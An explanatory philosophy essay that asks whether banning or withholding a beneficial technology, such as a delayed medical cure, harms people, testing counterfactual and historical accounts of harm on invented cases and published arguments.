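# Whether withholding the benefits of a technology counts as harming people

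## The question and the case used to test it

Philosophers of harm ask what it is for a person to be harmed, and what it is for someone else to have harmed them. The answers matter to medicine, law and any moral code with a rule against doing harm. Blows and poisonings are easy to classify as harm, but cases where people go without something good are harder. If a government blocks a medicine that could have existed next year, has it harmed the patients who die in the meantime, or has it only not helped them? The answer depends on the baseline, the condition against which we compare a person's actual condition to decide whether they were harmed.

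The delayed-cure case is an invented example that illustrates this with numbers. A state bans work on a medical technology that would have been ready within a year. Ana is ill, and her well-being on the day of the ban is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A year later it has fallen to 20, but with the technology it would have risen to 70. Ben is healthy, and his well-being stays at 80 all year. With the technology, it would have risen to 95.

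| | Day of the ban | A year later, under the ban | A year later, with the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 95 |

Well-being means how well a person's life is going for that person, which is how philosophers use the word according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Health is only part of it, so a healthy man can still gain 15 points. Well-being can be assessed at a moment or over a whole life. The figures for Ana and Ben are for single moments. Two are readings a year apart, and the third is what the reading would have been if the year had gone differently. The scale rests on two simplifying assumptions, that well-being comes in units and that a point for Ana is worth as much as a point for Ben.

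Ana is worse off by either comparison. Her 20 is 50 points below the 70 she would have had and 30 points below the 50 she started from. Ben is 15 points below the 95 he would have had, but no lower than the 80 he started from. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Ben, the ban and the technology and still disagree about whether he was harmed, and more medical evidence would not settle it. They would first have to choose a baseline, or find a way to judge harm without one.

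### Three families of account

Philosophers have mostly worked with three kinds of answer, and Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, sets them side by side.

On the counterfactual account, also called the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The baseline, 70 for Ana and 95 for Ben, is a condition that never came about.

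On the historical account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they were before. The baseline is how well off the person was before the event, which is 50 for Ana and 80 for Ben. Unruh calls this the temporal account. The name "historical" comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Rabenberg (2015) quotes in *Harm*.

On the noncomparative account, an event harms a person if it causes them to be in a condition that is bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. The account classes conditions as bad or not bad without comparing them to a baseline.

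Unruh expresses the difference using W for a person's actual level of welfare, C for a baseline and T for a fixed threshold. On a comparative account, a person is harmed when W is less than C, and on a noncomparative account, when W is less than T. The counterfactual and historical accounts differ only in what they use for C. A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't determine T, so anyone who applies the noncomparative account to Ana has to say how low is bad and justify that threshold.

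Unruh also insists on separating two questions that people often treat as one: whether a person is in a harmed state, and whether someone else harmed that person. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, the answer to both is yes. In the delayed-cure case the answers may differ, because Ana's disease takes her from 50 to 20, while the state withheld the cure that would have stopped it. Somebody could grant that Ana is in a harmed state and still deny that the state harmed her. The charge against a ban is always a charge of harming, so it requires both a harmed person and the right sort of connection between her condition and what the state did.

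None of the three families of accounts is generally accepted. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who surveyed the attempts to explain harm and found "a mess". A person judging a claim about withheld technology therefore has no agreed definition to rely on. The practical course is to apply each account to the case and see whether the verdict changes.

### Who says that delay harms people

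People make this accusation in real disputes too, though without tidy figures. In 2015, researchers published the first study to use gene editing in human embryos, and commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* called on scientists to strongly discourage such work or halt it. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that August in a Boston Globe op-ed, *The moral imperative for bioethics*, that the main moral duty of bioethics was to "get out of the way". He wrote that slowing research down had a "massive human cost", and that even a year's delay to an effective treatment "could spell death, suffering, or disability for millions of people". Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the moral imperative for bioethics*, thought "get out of the way" was overbroad but liked the underlying idea of welcoming new advances by default, unless there is strong reason to worry.

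Three days after Pinker's piece, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu defended him in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* (Savulescu 2015), saying he had recently made the same argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. He asked readers to imagine a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. "For every year a cure is delayed, 100,000 people die." He objected to needless obstruction by ethics committees, but said that neither he nor Pinker wanted to abolish ethical review of research. Earlier that summer, he had made a broader charge with three co-authors. *The moral imperative to continue gene editing research on human embryos* (Savulescu, Pugh and colleagues 2015) says that anyone who intentionally refrains from life-saving research is "morally responsible for the foreseeable, avoidable deaths" of those who could have benefited.

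The opposite view is much older than gene editing. *Who's Winning the IRB Wars?* (2018), an article about the boards that review research on human subjects, opens with a remark the philosopher Hans Jonas had made nearly fifty years earlier, that "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". Jonas granted that slower progress against a disease is grievous for the people who have it, but he held that the erosion of moral values would threaten society and slower progress would not. In Ana's case, Jonas seems to treat her illness as the baseline and the cure as something extra, whereas Pinker treats the cure as already on its way. They may not differ much about the facts of medical research, but they start from different baselines without stating them.

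Neither Pinker nor Savulescu quite says that delay harms anyone. Pinker calls it a cost. He mostly uses "harm" for what patients and research subjects need protection from, and for the distant dangers that he thinks critics exaggerate. He comes closest with a stock phrase, when he says that policy built on long-range technological prediction is almost certain "to do more harm than good". Savulescu comes closer. He asks whether bioethics has done more good than harm, but immediately corrects the question to whether the harm it has prevented outweighs "the harm it has failed to prevent". If the deaths from delay are among the harms it failed to prevent, the committees let those people die, which is a different accusation from having harmed them.

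The phrase "morally responsible" doesn't establish harm either, because people are often responsible for things they merely allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of houseplants that die because their owner never watered them. So one can accept Savulescu and Pugh's sentence about avoidable deaths and still ask whether those who held the research back harmed the people who died or only did not help them.

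Savulescu may not mind whether the ban is called a harm. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate* traces his position to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that maximises utility, which implies that there is no morally relevant difference between killing and letting die. A utilitarian can count Ana's 50 lost points without deciding whether the ban harmed her. The word matters to most people who are not utilitarians, because they hold that harming someone needs a stronger justification than not helping them. If the ban is a harm, the state has to meet that higher standard. People now have the same dispute about AI, and some claim that stopping the technology imposes on others without their consent, just as building it does.

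### What to settle before applying any test

The phrase "withholding a technology" covers acts that have little in common. Applying any account of harm to one of these acts requires first establishing four facts about it.

The cases differ in who acts. In the delayed-cure case, the actor is a state, which can force others to obey. In Savulescu's op-ed, the actors are ethics committees, which mostly slow research down. The commentators in *Nature* and *Science* could only make recommendations, since they had no power to stop anything. An accusation against "those who delay the cure" groups all of them together, along with any researcher who preferred to work on something else.

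Withholding a technology can take several forms. A laboratory might never start the work, or a company might abandon it halfway. A government might refuse to fund it or forbid everyone else from doing it. The embryo-editing paper mixes these forms. Its title refers to a "moral imperative to continue", the sentence about avoidable deaths condemns refraining, and the proposal it opposes was a moratorium. *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* (Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, 2016) refers more carefully to "allowing and funding" a technology, since a state can allow something without funding it. Bans also vary in scope. Savulescu and Pugh's paper opposes a blanket ban on research but suggests that people worried about designer babies could ban the use of gene editing to enhance normal traits.

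The table of Ana's and Ben's scores doesn't distinguish between these acts. Ana would be at 20 instead of 70 if the state banned the technology, if the state declined to fund it and nobody else would pay for it, or if the only scientist able to build it chose other work. If the ban harms her and the scientist's choice doesn't, the reason must be something other than the size of her loss. In the delayed-cure case, the state forbids work that others were able and willing to do.

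It also matters whether the people affected are the same either way, because a comparison like the one made for Ana requires a person who exists in both outcomes. Ana and Ben are both alive on the day of the ban, and both would have been alive a year later with or without the technology, so the same Ana who is at 20 would have been at 70. Savulescu and his co-authors estimate that gene editing of embryos could benefit nearly 8 million children a year, but most of those children do not exist when anyone decides about the research. Some policies also determine which children are born. Chan (2019) argues in *Commentary on 'Moral reasons to edit the human genome'* that medicine which lets people survive and have families cannot have worsened the position of their direct descendants, who would not otherwise exist.

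The last question is whether the technology already exists. Locking up a drug that sits in a warehouse differs from halting work on an idea, if only because one can test the drug. Ana's technology does not exist on the day of the ban. The case stipulates that it would have been ready within the year, worked, and reached her. Chan, who is not against editing the human genome, objects that the "moral imperative" argument likewise assumes that the technology will be safe, effective, cost-efficient and equitably available. Savulescu concedes that promising lines of research, including stem cells, had not yet produced life-saving cures, though he thinks even failed research adds to the knowledge that does. Outside an invented case, then, a doctor could in principle observe Ana's 20, but her 70 would be a forecast, and the accusation that the ban deprived her of 50 points would depend on that forecast's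 accuracy.

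## First test: compare with what would otherwise have happened

On the counterfactual account, Ana's baseline is the 70 she would have reached without the ban. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, states the account as an "if and only if", so being worse off on balance than she would have been without an event is both necessary and sufficient for the event to have harmed her overall. It benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it. With W for her well-being and e for the event, the amount of harm is

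harm = W(without e) − W(with e), when this is positive.

A negative result means the event benefited the person, and zero means it left them neither better nor worse off. The ban therefore harmed Ana by 50 points and Ben by 15.

The formula measures overall harm, which counts everything good and bad that the event does to a person. In Carlson's example, someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has harmed you in one respect but has probably benefited you overall. If the technology had side effects, Ana's 70 must be the figure after subtracting them.

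The formula must also specify when well-being is measured. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015) discusses the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who loses the use of his legs in an accident and then receives better bionic ones. The accident harmed him if we measure his well-being just afterwards, but benefited him if we measure it after the operation. Ana's loss of 50 is for a single day. Over her whole life, the loss would depend on how long she lives and whether the technology reaches her later.

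To judge whether a proposed ban would harm Ana, a legislator needs to compare her well-being if the ban passes with her well-being if it does not. Her current well-being of 50 is neither of these figures, though it is easy to use it by mistake. Carlson gives a similar case, asking whether escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit you. The sensible comparison is between escaping and staying in the camp, and your actual life, in which you were never there, is irrelevant.

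### Why so many philosophers accept it

Carlson argues against this account of harm but calls it probably the most widely held. It is simple because it needs no list of bad conditions and no threshold, and one subtraction measures both harm and benefit. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* begins with a student whose vaccination hurts her arm but keeps her from falling ill. The vaccination benefits her overall because she would have been worse off without it. The account also gives degrees of harm, which are needed to weigh one person's loss against another's.

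Death is a good test of the account, because a dead person is not in pain and has no symptoms. The philosopher Matthew Hanser objects that being dead has no value for a person, not even a neutral one, so there is nothing to compare with being alive. Carlson responds by comparing whole lives. If you die in an accident tomorrow and would otherwise have had mostly good years ahead, your life contains less well-being than it would have, so the accident harmed you. Northcott prefers to give being dead a value of zero, as people seem to do when they say somebody would be better off dead. With either approach, if Ana had died during the year, we could still use the account to measure what she lost.

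The account also covers cases in which the victim's condition does not change. Suppose somebody prevents a surgeon from operating to cure your blindness. Your sight is no worse than before, but Northcott thinks this person has harmed you, and the obvious explanation is that you would otherwise have been able to see. Ben's case has the same structure, since his score did not change either.

### Batman keeps the golf clubs

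Ben's case also raises problems for the account. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) lists five serious objections to it, two of which bear directly on withheld technology. One is preemption, where a second misfortune would have happened if the first had not. The other is the omission problem, which is that the account counts mere failures to benefit people as harms.

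The best-known illustration of the omission problem is Ben Bradley's, which Immerman reproduces in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them. When Batman mentions this to the Joker, the Joker asks why he doesn't keep them for himself, and Batman does. Robin would have been better off had Batman not changed his mind, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman's decision harmed him. To many people this seems plainly wrong, because Batman only failed to benefit Robin, who has exactly what he had before.

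One defence is that Batman didn't do anything, and there is no harm without an action. Immerman changes the story so that the Joker persuades Batman to give him the golf clubs. Handing them over is an action, but it still doesn't seem to harm Robin.

However, the account does not imply that people are harmed whenever they go without something good. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, explain why with an example of Klocksiem's. Clark has a $50 bill, wonders whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides not to. Jimmy would have been better off with the money. But if Clark hadn't made that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would still have received nothing. For Jimmy to count as harmed, there must be an event without which he would have been better off, and there may not be one.

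The ban is the required kind of event because, by assumption, the technology in the delayed-cure case would have arrived without it. A researcher who idly considers working on the technology and decides against it may be more like Clark.

### Attempts to clear Batman

Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, keeps the counterfactual comparison but adds that an event harms a person only if it makes him occupy his level of well-being, rather than merely allowing him to. When Batman keeps the clubs, he merely allows Robin to stay at the level he was already at. If Batman had delivered the clubs and the Joker had taken them from Robin's porch, the Joker would have made Robin occupy that same level. Purves can therefore say that the Joker harms Robin and Batman doesn't, which is what most people think.

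Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg replied with another golfing case, which Carlson and colleagues reuse. Batman has two sets of clubs, one excellent and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, which makes Robin much happier. If Batman hadn't given him that set, he would have given him the excellent one. The gift meets both of Purves's conditions for harm, while keeping all the clubs would have met only one. This is because the gift makes Robin as well off as he is, and he would otherwise have been better off.

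Purves's account also gives a bad result in medicine. Suppose a clinic gives Ben a treatment that raises him from 80 to 90, when it would otherwise have given him one that raised him to 95. On this account, the clinic has harmed him by 5 points. If it had turned him away, it would merely have allowed him to stay at 80, and wouldn't have harmed him at all. An account of harm is mistaken if it gives Ben a complaint against a clinic that treats him but none against one that refuses.

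Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, accepts that Robin is harmed but denies that Batman harms him. Much as Unruh does, he separates whether there is a harm from who, if anyone, did it. He holds that an agent does harm only if he is causally or morally responsible for a final harm, which is a harm whose harmfulness doesn't come from a further harm it causes. Stubbing your toe is harmful because of the pain that follows, and the pain is a final harm. Batman's part in Robin's loss is passive and he breaks no obligation, so Klocksiem concludes that Batman does no harm. Applied to the ban, this would mean that Ana's loss of 50 points establishes that she was harmed, but not that the state harmed her.

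Carlson and colleagues reply that the original complaint was about Batman's decision, and that Klocksiem still has to say the decision harmed Robin. They also find it hard to see how someone can do something that is a harm to Robin without harming him, since anyone who gives a kick thereby kicks. Finally, they argue that Klocksiem's view is no better than Purves's in the case of the two sets of clubs. Batman plays an active part in Robin's getting the very good set, so on that view he does harm by giving it and would have done none by giving nothing.

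In their most instructive objection, they ask what Robin's final harm is. Nothing painful happened to him, so the only plausible candidate is an absence, such as his not being as happy as the clubs would have made him. But if such absences are events, then Jimmy's not receiving $50 is an event too, and without it Jimmy would have been better off. People would then be harmed every time they were not benefited. They would even be harmed nearly every time they were benefited, because a man who receives $50 also does not receive $1,000.

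Neil Feit, who defends the counterfactual account in *Bad Things* (2023), accepts that failing to benefit someone can harm him. On his view, Batman's decision harmed Robin, and our first reaction to the case was mistaken. This avoids all the difficulties about making, allowing and final harms, and it fits the formula better than any of the repairs. It also fits Ben's case, because his 15 points are as real a loss as any 15 of Ana's 50.

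This test makes it harder to defend the common view that harming is worse than failing to benefit. If the Joker harms Robin by taking the clubs from his porch and Batman harms him equally by keeping them, we can't explain why only the Joker did wrong by saying that he harmed Robin. Anyone who agrees with Feit has to find the explanation elsewhere, perhaps in who owned the clubs or in the moral difference between doing and allowing. Likewise, a critic of the ban would be correct on this view to call it a harm, but that doesn't yet show that the ban needs a stronger justification than a refusal to help.

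### Harm as a guide to choosing

Carlson thinks the counterfactual account has a deeper fault than misclassifying the golf clubs case. We care about harm because it gives us reasons. You have a reason to choose an action that would benefit you over one that would not, and a similar reason to avoid harming other people. Carlson argues that the account is inconsistent with even the first, self-interested reason.

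His example is a game of darts. Board 1 pays $1,000, and a thin ring around it pays $1,200. Board 2 pays $100 and has no ring. A miss pays nothing. You are good enough to hit either board but not to hit the ring on purpose. Suppose that if you hit board 1, your dart would otherwise have landed in the ring, and that if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything. Hitting board 1 then leaves you $200 worse off, and hitting board 2 leaves you $100 better off. The account therefore implies that winning $1,000 harms you and winning $100 benefits you, even though you obviously have no reason to aim at board 2.

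One could object that nobody knows where the dart would otherwise have gone. Perhaps it might either have hit the ring or missed it. Carlson replies that hitting board 1 then neither harms nor benefits you, because it is no longer true that you would have been better off otherwise. Hitting board 2 still benefits you, so the conflict remains. He makes the same point about events that nobody chooses, using coin tosses. Winning $1,000 on tails is a harm if heads would have paid $2,000, and losing $1,000 is a benefit if heads would have cost $2,000.

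A health ministry could face the same problem. Suppose that programme A would raise Ana to 60, but a ministry that adopted it would otherwise have adopted something better and raised her to 70. Programme B would leave her at 25, but a ministry that adopted it would otherwise have done nothing and left her at 20. By this test, A would harm Ana by 10 and B would benefit her by 5. An official who applied the test to each programme separately, and had promised never to harm a patient, would choose B, so Ana would finish the year at 25 when she could have been at 60.

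The natural remedy is to compare A directly with B, but it is hard to turn this into a new definition of harm. Carlson considers the proposal that an action harms a person whenever the agent could have done something better for that person. This gives sensible results in the darts game, but it also implies that you harm a stranger by giving her $1,000 out of kindness if you could have given her $2,000.

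Northcott makes harm relative to a stated alternative. The ban harms Ana compared with permission, and it may benefit her compared with some harsher measure. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the ban harms her. Carlson, borrowing from Bradley, replies that nearly every action harms someone relative to one alternative and benefits them relative to another, so a rule against harming people would be impossible to obey. Alastair Norcross concludes that, in essence, no acts really harm. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against him.

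Thieme proposes a more elaborate repair. In his example, Arya has a painful disease and a choice of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug would relieve some symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would do nothing, leaving her even worse off. She likes blue and doesn't know what the drugs do, so she takes the first blue one. Had she not taken it, she would have taken the useless one. The counterfactual account implies that the drug she took benefited her overall, although she had no good reason to take it when she could have taken the red one.

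Thieme thinks the account goes wrong because it compares every act with its own absence, however narrowly we describe the act. He first sorts the available outcomes into two groups, according to whether the life in each is close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting. An outcome is close enough when it resembles the best outcome more than the worst. An act harms a person if it commits her to the worse group and she would have been better off in the other one. Both blue drugs lead to outcomes in the worse group for Arya, so taking either one harms her, even if she would otherwise have taken the other blue drug.

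Thieme's account handles the two sets of golf clubs well, because a very good set is closer to an excellent set than to none. But it still implies that Robin is harmed in Bradley's original case. It has the same problem with Ben. If the state can only permit the technology or ban it, the better outcome and the worse one always fall into different groups, so the account implies that the ban harms Ben as well as Ana.

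The grouping also depends on what else the state could have done. If the figures in the table are whole-life levels, and the state could also have done something monstrous that would have left everyone at 0, the ban would now count as a benefit to Ben, because his 80 is closer to 95 than to 0. It would still harm Ana, because her 20 is closer to 0 than to 70. This separates Ana from Ben, as many people would like to do, but only by reference to an atrocity that nobody was considering.

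### When something else would have stopped the cure

In the delayed-cure case, only the ban keeps Ana from getting the technology. Real technologies usually face more than one obstacle. Suppose that if the state had not passed the ban, it would have seized the laboratories instead. Ana would have been at 20 either way, and 20 − 20 = 0. The formula therefore implies that the ban did not harm her, even though it stopped a cure that the state could have allowed.

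This problem is called preemption, and critics of the counterfactual account often consider it the account's worst. Immerman uses an example from Norcross in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight, furious with a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Choking Phil therefore left him better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that it did not harm him.

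Immerman proposes a different baseline, on which you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. Knight harmed Phil by choking him, because Phil would otherwise have gone about his day in peace. Batman didn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs, since Robin would have had no clubs if Batman had done nothing. Immerman calls this the worse than nothing account, and it handles both preemption and the omission problem. It would also distinguish a state that bans the technology from one that declines to pay for it, since declining to pay looks like a way of doing nothing.

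His answer changes when someone else causes the second obstacle. Suppose a neighbouring country was about to cut off an ingredient that the technology needs. If Ana's own state had done nothing, she would still have been at 20.

| What would have stopped the cure without the ban | Harm to Ana on the counterfactual account | Harm to Ana on Immerman's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| The same state, by seizing the laboratories | 0 | 50 |
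| A neighbouring country, by cutting off an ingredient | 0 | 0 |

Immerman knows that the last row will bother people. In his version of the case, two rival gangsters have orders to kill a politician, and one kills him knowing that the other would have done it anyway. Immerman thinks it is not so clear that the killer harmed the politician. He compares the killing to pushing a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which he thinks neither harms nor benefits her because she would have died either way.

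He has a better suggestion for cases where several people act, which is to ask whether their actions together left the victim worse off than if none of them had acted. Feit similarly argues that several events can harm a person together. This matters if two countries both ban the technology and either ban alone would have kept its benefits from Ana. Each government can truthfully say that lifting its own ban would have changed nothing for her, but the two bans together left her 50 points worse off.

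It is also hard to say what it means for a state to do nothing. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman specifies that it means doing nothing during the period in which the agent acted. Suppose an older law already forbids anyone to sell a medical technology without a licence. If the state does nothing this year, Ana goes without the cure, so refusing the licence makes her no worse off. In a country without such a law, a ban would harm her by 50. Patients in both countries would lose the same treatment for the same year, but that year's decision would harm only those in the country without the older law.

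### Where the comparison goes wrong in practice

Most people who use the counterfactual account will never meet a case as neat as Bobby Knight's, and are more likely to go wrong by choosing an alternative that suits them. Northcott points out that almost everyone is worse off than they would be in some alternative, if we allow science-fiction worlds without ageing or disease. His remedy is to tie the question to a particular event. If a man died in an accident at fifty, the relevant comparison is with how long he would have lived without the accident, not with immortality.

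For Ana, the test compares the ban with what would have happened without it, which may not be free and immediate access. Suppose the legislature would otherwise have passed a bill requiring two years of safety trials. A year later, Ana would have been at 20 under that bill too. On the plain counterfactual account, the ban has not harmed her by then, though it may have by the third year. A critic who puts her loss at 50 is comparing the ban with a policy that nobody was going to adopt. Supporters of a ban can make the same mistake by comparing it with a disaster that was never likely.

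Immerman warns against comparing the ban with what a decent government would have done, because harming someone and breaking an obligation are different things. In his example, a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent does what a parent ought to do and still harms the dog. Likewise, a state might be right to ban a dangerous technology and still harm Ana by doing it. If the baseline were what the state ought to have done, nobody could decide whether the ban harmed her without first deciding whether it was right, so the harm couldn't be used as an argument against the ban.

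The other common mistake is to forget that Ana's 70 is a forecast. If the technology would have failed in trials, or would have worked but cost more than she could pay, the true baseline is 20 and the ban made her no worse off. If it would have left her at 10, the ban benefited her by 10 points.

Under the definition, the ban harmed Ana only if she would have been better off without it, so saying that the technology might have worked doesn't help much. Carlson's reply about the darts applies here as well. If all we can truly say is that she might have been at 70 and might have been at 20, then it is not true that she would have been better off, and the ban neither harmed nor benefited her. Someone who wants to say that it did her some harm by taking away a chance of recovery would have to add a way of counting chances to the formula.

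### What follows if the ban harmed Ana

The delayed-cure case stipulates all of this in Ana's favour, so on the counterfactual account the ban harmed her. By the same reasoning, it harmed Ben too. Ben is healthy, lost nothing he had, and may never learn what he missed, but these facts don't affect the comparison. On this account, his 15 points differ from Ana's 50 only in amount. Anyone who thinks Ana's case is different in kind, because she was ill and getting worse, is relying on something other than the counterfactual account.

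The conclusion extends beyond medicine. Immerman describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but who would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that cheered her up even more. On the counterfactual account, the kind words harmed her. The account implies the same about any action that leaves someone without a good, however small, that they would otherwise have had.

The same is true of Ana's other possible benefactors. Suppose there had been no ban, but a foundation had been about to pay for the technology and spent the money on an opera house instead. Or suppose the one scientist able to build it had been about to start, but took a job in another field. If Ana would otherwise have been at 70, then by this test the foundation and the scientist each harmed her by 50 points, as much as the state did.

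## Second test: compare with how people were before

On the historical account, the ban hasn't harmed Ben, because he is still at 80. Batman's change of mind hasn't harmed Robin either, because Robin had no golf clubs before it and has none now. On the counterfactual account, it is irrelevant that neither of them lost anything he had.

Ana's case is harder because the historical account comes in two versions, both stated by Immerman. On the plain version, an action harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than before. On the causal version, it harms them if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before.

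On the plain version of the test, the ban harmed Ana by 50 − 20 = 30 points. But that subtraction uses only her well-being before and after, and nothing about the ban itself. If the state had also changed the bus timetable that day, the test would count the new timetable as harming her by 30 points too.

In Immerman's example, a doctor treats a patient with a worsening disease, and the treatment slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, so on the plain version of the test, the treatment harmed him. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose drug left Ana at 35 instead of 20 would have harmed her by 15 points. Immerman points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, which holds the disease constant.

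Unruh defends the plain version by using it only to decide whether a person is in a harmed state, leaving open who or what put them there. The declining patient is in a harmed state, though a less severe one than he would have been in without the drug. It doesn't follow that the doctor harmed him. In Ana's case, the plain version establishes that she has suffered a harm of 30, but blaming the state for it requires the causal version.

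### The case for looking backwards

The legal scholar Stephen Perry gave an early defence of the historical comparison at a symposium on compensation in law, in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). He argues mainly from cases of preemption. Suppose somebody sets a fire that burns down your house. A second fire would have reached the house at exactly the same moment if the first had not used up the fuel in between. On the counterfactual account, the first fire did you no harm. Perry thinks this is plainly wrong. You had a house and the fire destroyed it, and he sees no need to ask what else might have happened to it.

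Perry's other complaint is the omission problem. One could try to solve it by requiring that the event caused the person's condition, while still judging that condition by what would otherwise have happened. Perry finds this combination artificial, because the causal requirement is separate from the comparison and is added just to avoid awkward results. The historical account doesn't need this added requirement, because a worsening over time is already a causal process.

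He concludes that a person has been harmed only if something has caused one of their relevant interests to get worse over time. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since he thinks some setbacks may be too trivial, or affect the wrong kind of interest, to count as harms.

Yan Kai Zhou later defended the causal version as a full definition in *What it means for an event to harm* (2024). On this definition, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. The broader view that harming is causing someone to be worse off has become a popular alternative to the counterfactual account, but it leaves open what "worse off" is measured against. Zhou argues for the person's earlier condition, which he says the literature has relatively neglected. In an earlier paper, *What it means to suffer harm*, he defended the plain comparison as an account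 of suffering harm, while calling it the most unpopular account there is.

Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about what caused what, not on a particular theory of causation. He assumes only that simple counterfactual theories are false. On such a theory, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. A defender of the historical account would want to avoid this, because the fire would then not count as a cause of the loss of your house, which would have burned anyway, and the problem that Perry wanted to escape would return.

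The historical account also clearly implies that the clinic didn't harm Ben by raising him from 80 to 90 when it could have raised him to 95, and that it wouldn't have harmed him by turning him away. Perry discusses a doctor who improves a patient's condition less than she should have, and says she has failed to confer a benefit, even if she had a duty to confer it.

If we define benefit in the same way as harm, supporters of a ban can't say that it benefits people merely by protecting them from a dangerous technology. Suppose the technology would have poisoned Ben and left him at 40. The ban leaves him at 80, where he started, so on this account it hasn't benefited him. Immerman raises a related objection. Somebody pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which saves her life but skins her knee. The push leaves her worse off than before, yet Immerman thinks it did not harm her overall.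 Zhou's definition is about harm in one respect, though, and it is much easier to accept that the push harmed her knee. Perry likewise counts it as a harm when a rescuer has to break a man's arm to save his life, though the rescue may justify it.

### What made Ana worse

On the causal version, the ban harmed Ana only if it caused her to fall from 50 to 20. Her disease caused that fall, but this doesn't rule out the ban as another cause, because a fall can have more than one. When two fires join and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, Perry counts both as causes.

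To conclude that the ban did not harm Ana, one also needs the premise that it was not a cause of her decline. Perry holds that pure omissions can't be causes, because causes are events and omissions aren't. On this view, a state that merely declined to fund the technology would not have caused her decline. But passing a ban is an event, so Perry's view doesn't rule it out as a cause.

Showing that the ban did not harm Ana requires a stronger premise, that stopping a cure does not in itself make someone a cause of what the disease then does. Philosophers dispute this, as they dispute whether a person who blocks a rescue causes the death. A simple counterfactual theory of causation implies that the ban caused Ana's fall to 20, because without it she would have risen to 70. Zhou rejects theories of that kind, but common sense might still give us a reason to call the ban a cause.

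| What caused Ana's fall | Harm the ban did to Ana | Harm the ban did to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The disease and not the ban | 0 | 0 |
| The disease and the ban together | 30 | 0 |

So the claim that "the disease harmed her, and the state only let it" does not follow from the historical account, because someone could accept the same account and the same figures and conclude that the ban harmed her by 30.

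But the ban can't have harmed Ana by more than 30 points. The 20 points between the 50 she had and the 70 she was going to have are a benefit she never received. Perry allows that those 20 may still count toward compensation, because he thinks courts should often set it by asking what would have happened without the wrong. If the ban did harm Ana, she might therefore be owed something for all 50 points. Ben would get nothing under the same argument, because he has no harm to be compensated for.

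Ana's decline may be a harm even though her disease was bound to get worse. Rabenberg rejects the idea that people suffer harm only when things go worse than they could reasonably expect. He argues that a terminally ill patient can reasonably expect only decline, yet each stage of it harms her.

### People who were never any better off

The historical account has most trouble with bad outcomes that involve no decline. Suppose Cora was born with an illness that has kept her at 40 all her life. A medicine that would raise her to 75 arrives on her doorstep, and a thief takes it. The counterfactual account puts the harm at 35, but on the historical account she has no complaint against the thief about her health, because she is as ill as she was before.

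Northcott counts cases of this sort, including his own case of the man who stops a surgeon from curing your blindness, as a general counterexample to the historical account. If a banned technology would have cured Cora, the ban leaves her at 40. On that account, no premise about causes can make this a harm, because her level didn't fall. The ban may have harmed Ana, who was at 50 when the state acted, but it can't have harmed Cora, who has never been that high.

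To solve this problem, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that stopping someone from getting better takes away some of her chance of getting better, and that this loss is perhaps itself a worsening. Rabenberg rejects this for three reasons. First, it would imply that everyone who misses a benefit through someone's interference is harmed, so Ben would count as harmed after all. Second, it makes the chance of improvement a part of well-being, which leads to a contradiction. Someone as well off as possible in every respect would have no chance of improving, and would therefore lack a part of well-being. Third, the parts of well-being are worth having for their own sake, but we want a good chance of recovery only for the sake of the recovery.

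Perry has a better reply, at least to the theft. He discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a kidnapper detains a woman who would otherwise have entered the Miss America pageant and won a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before her detention. Perry disagrees, because she lost the option of entering. He counts that loss as the harm and the lost prize as damage that follows from it. The thief likewise took away Cora's option of taking her medicine, along with her property. Her 35 points would then be damage that follows from the theft. This supports the verdict most people want, but it is odd to make the harm a loss of choice, because a thief who takes medicine from a baby seems to do the same kind of harm, and the baby had no choice to make.

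A similar problem arises when someone stops a person from recovering naturally. In Rabenberg's example, a man has a cold that would clear up today, but somebody warms the room by a few degrees and the germs survive another day. His cold gets no worse. Rabenberg thinks that warming the room still harms the man, and gives up the historical account for this reason.

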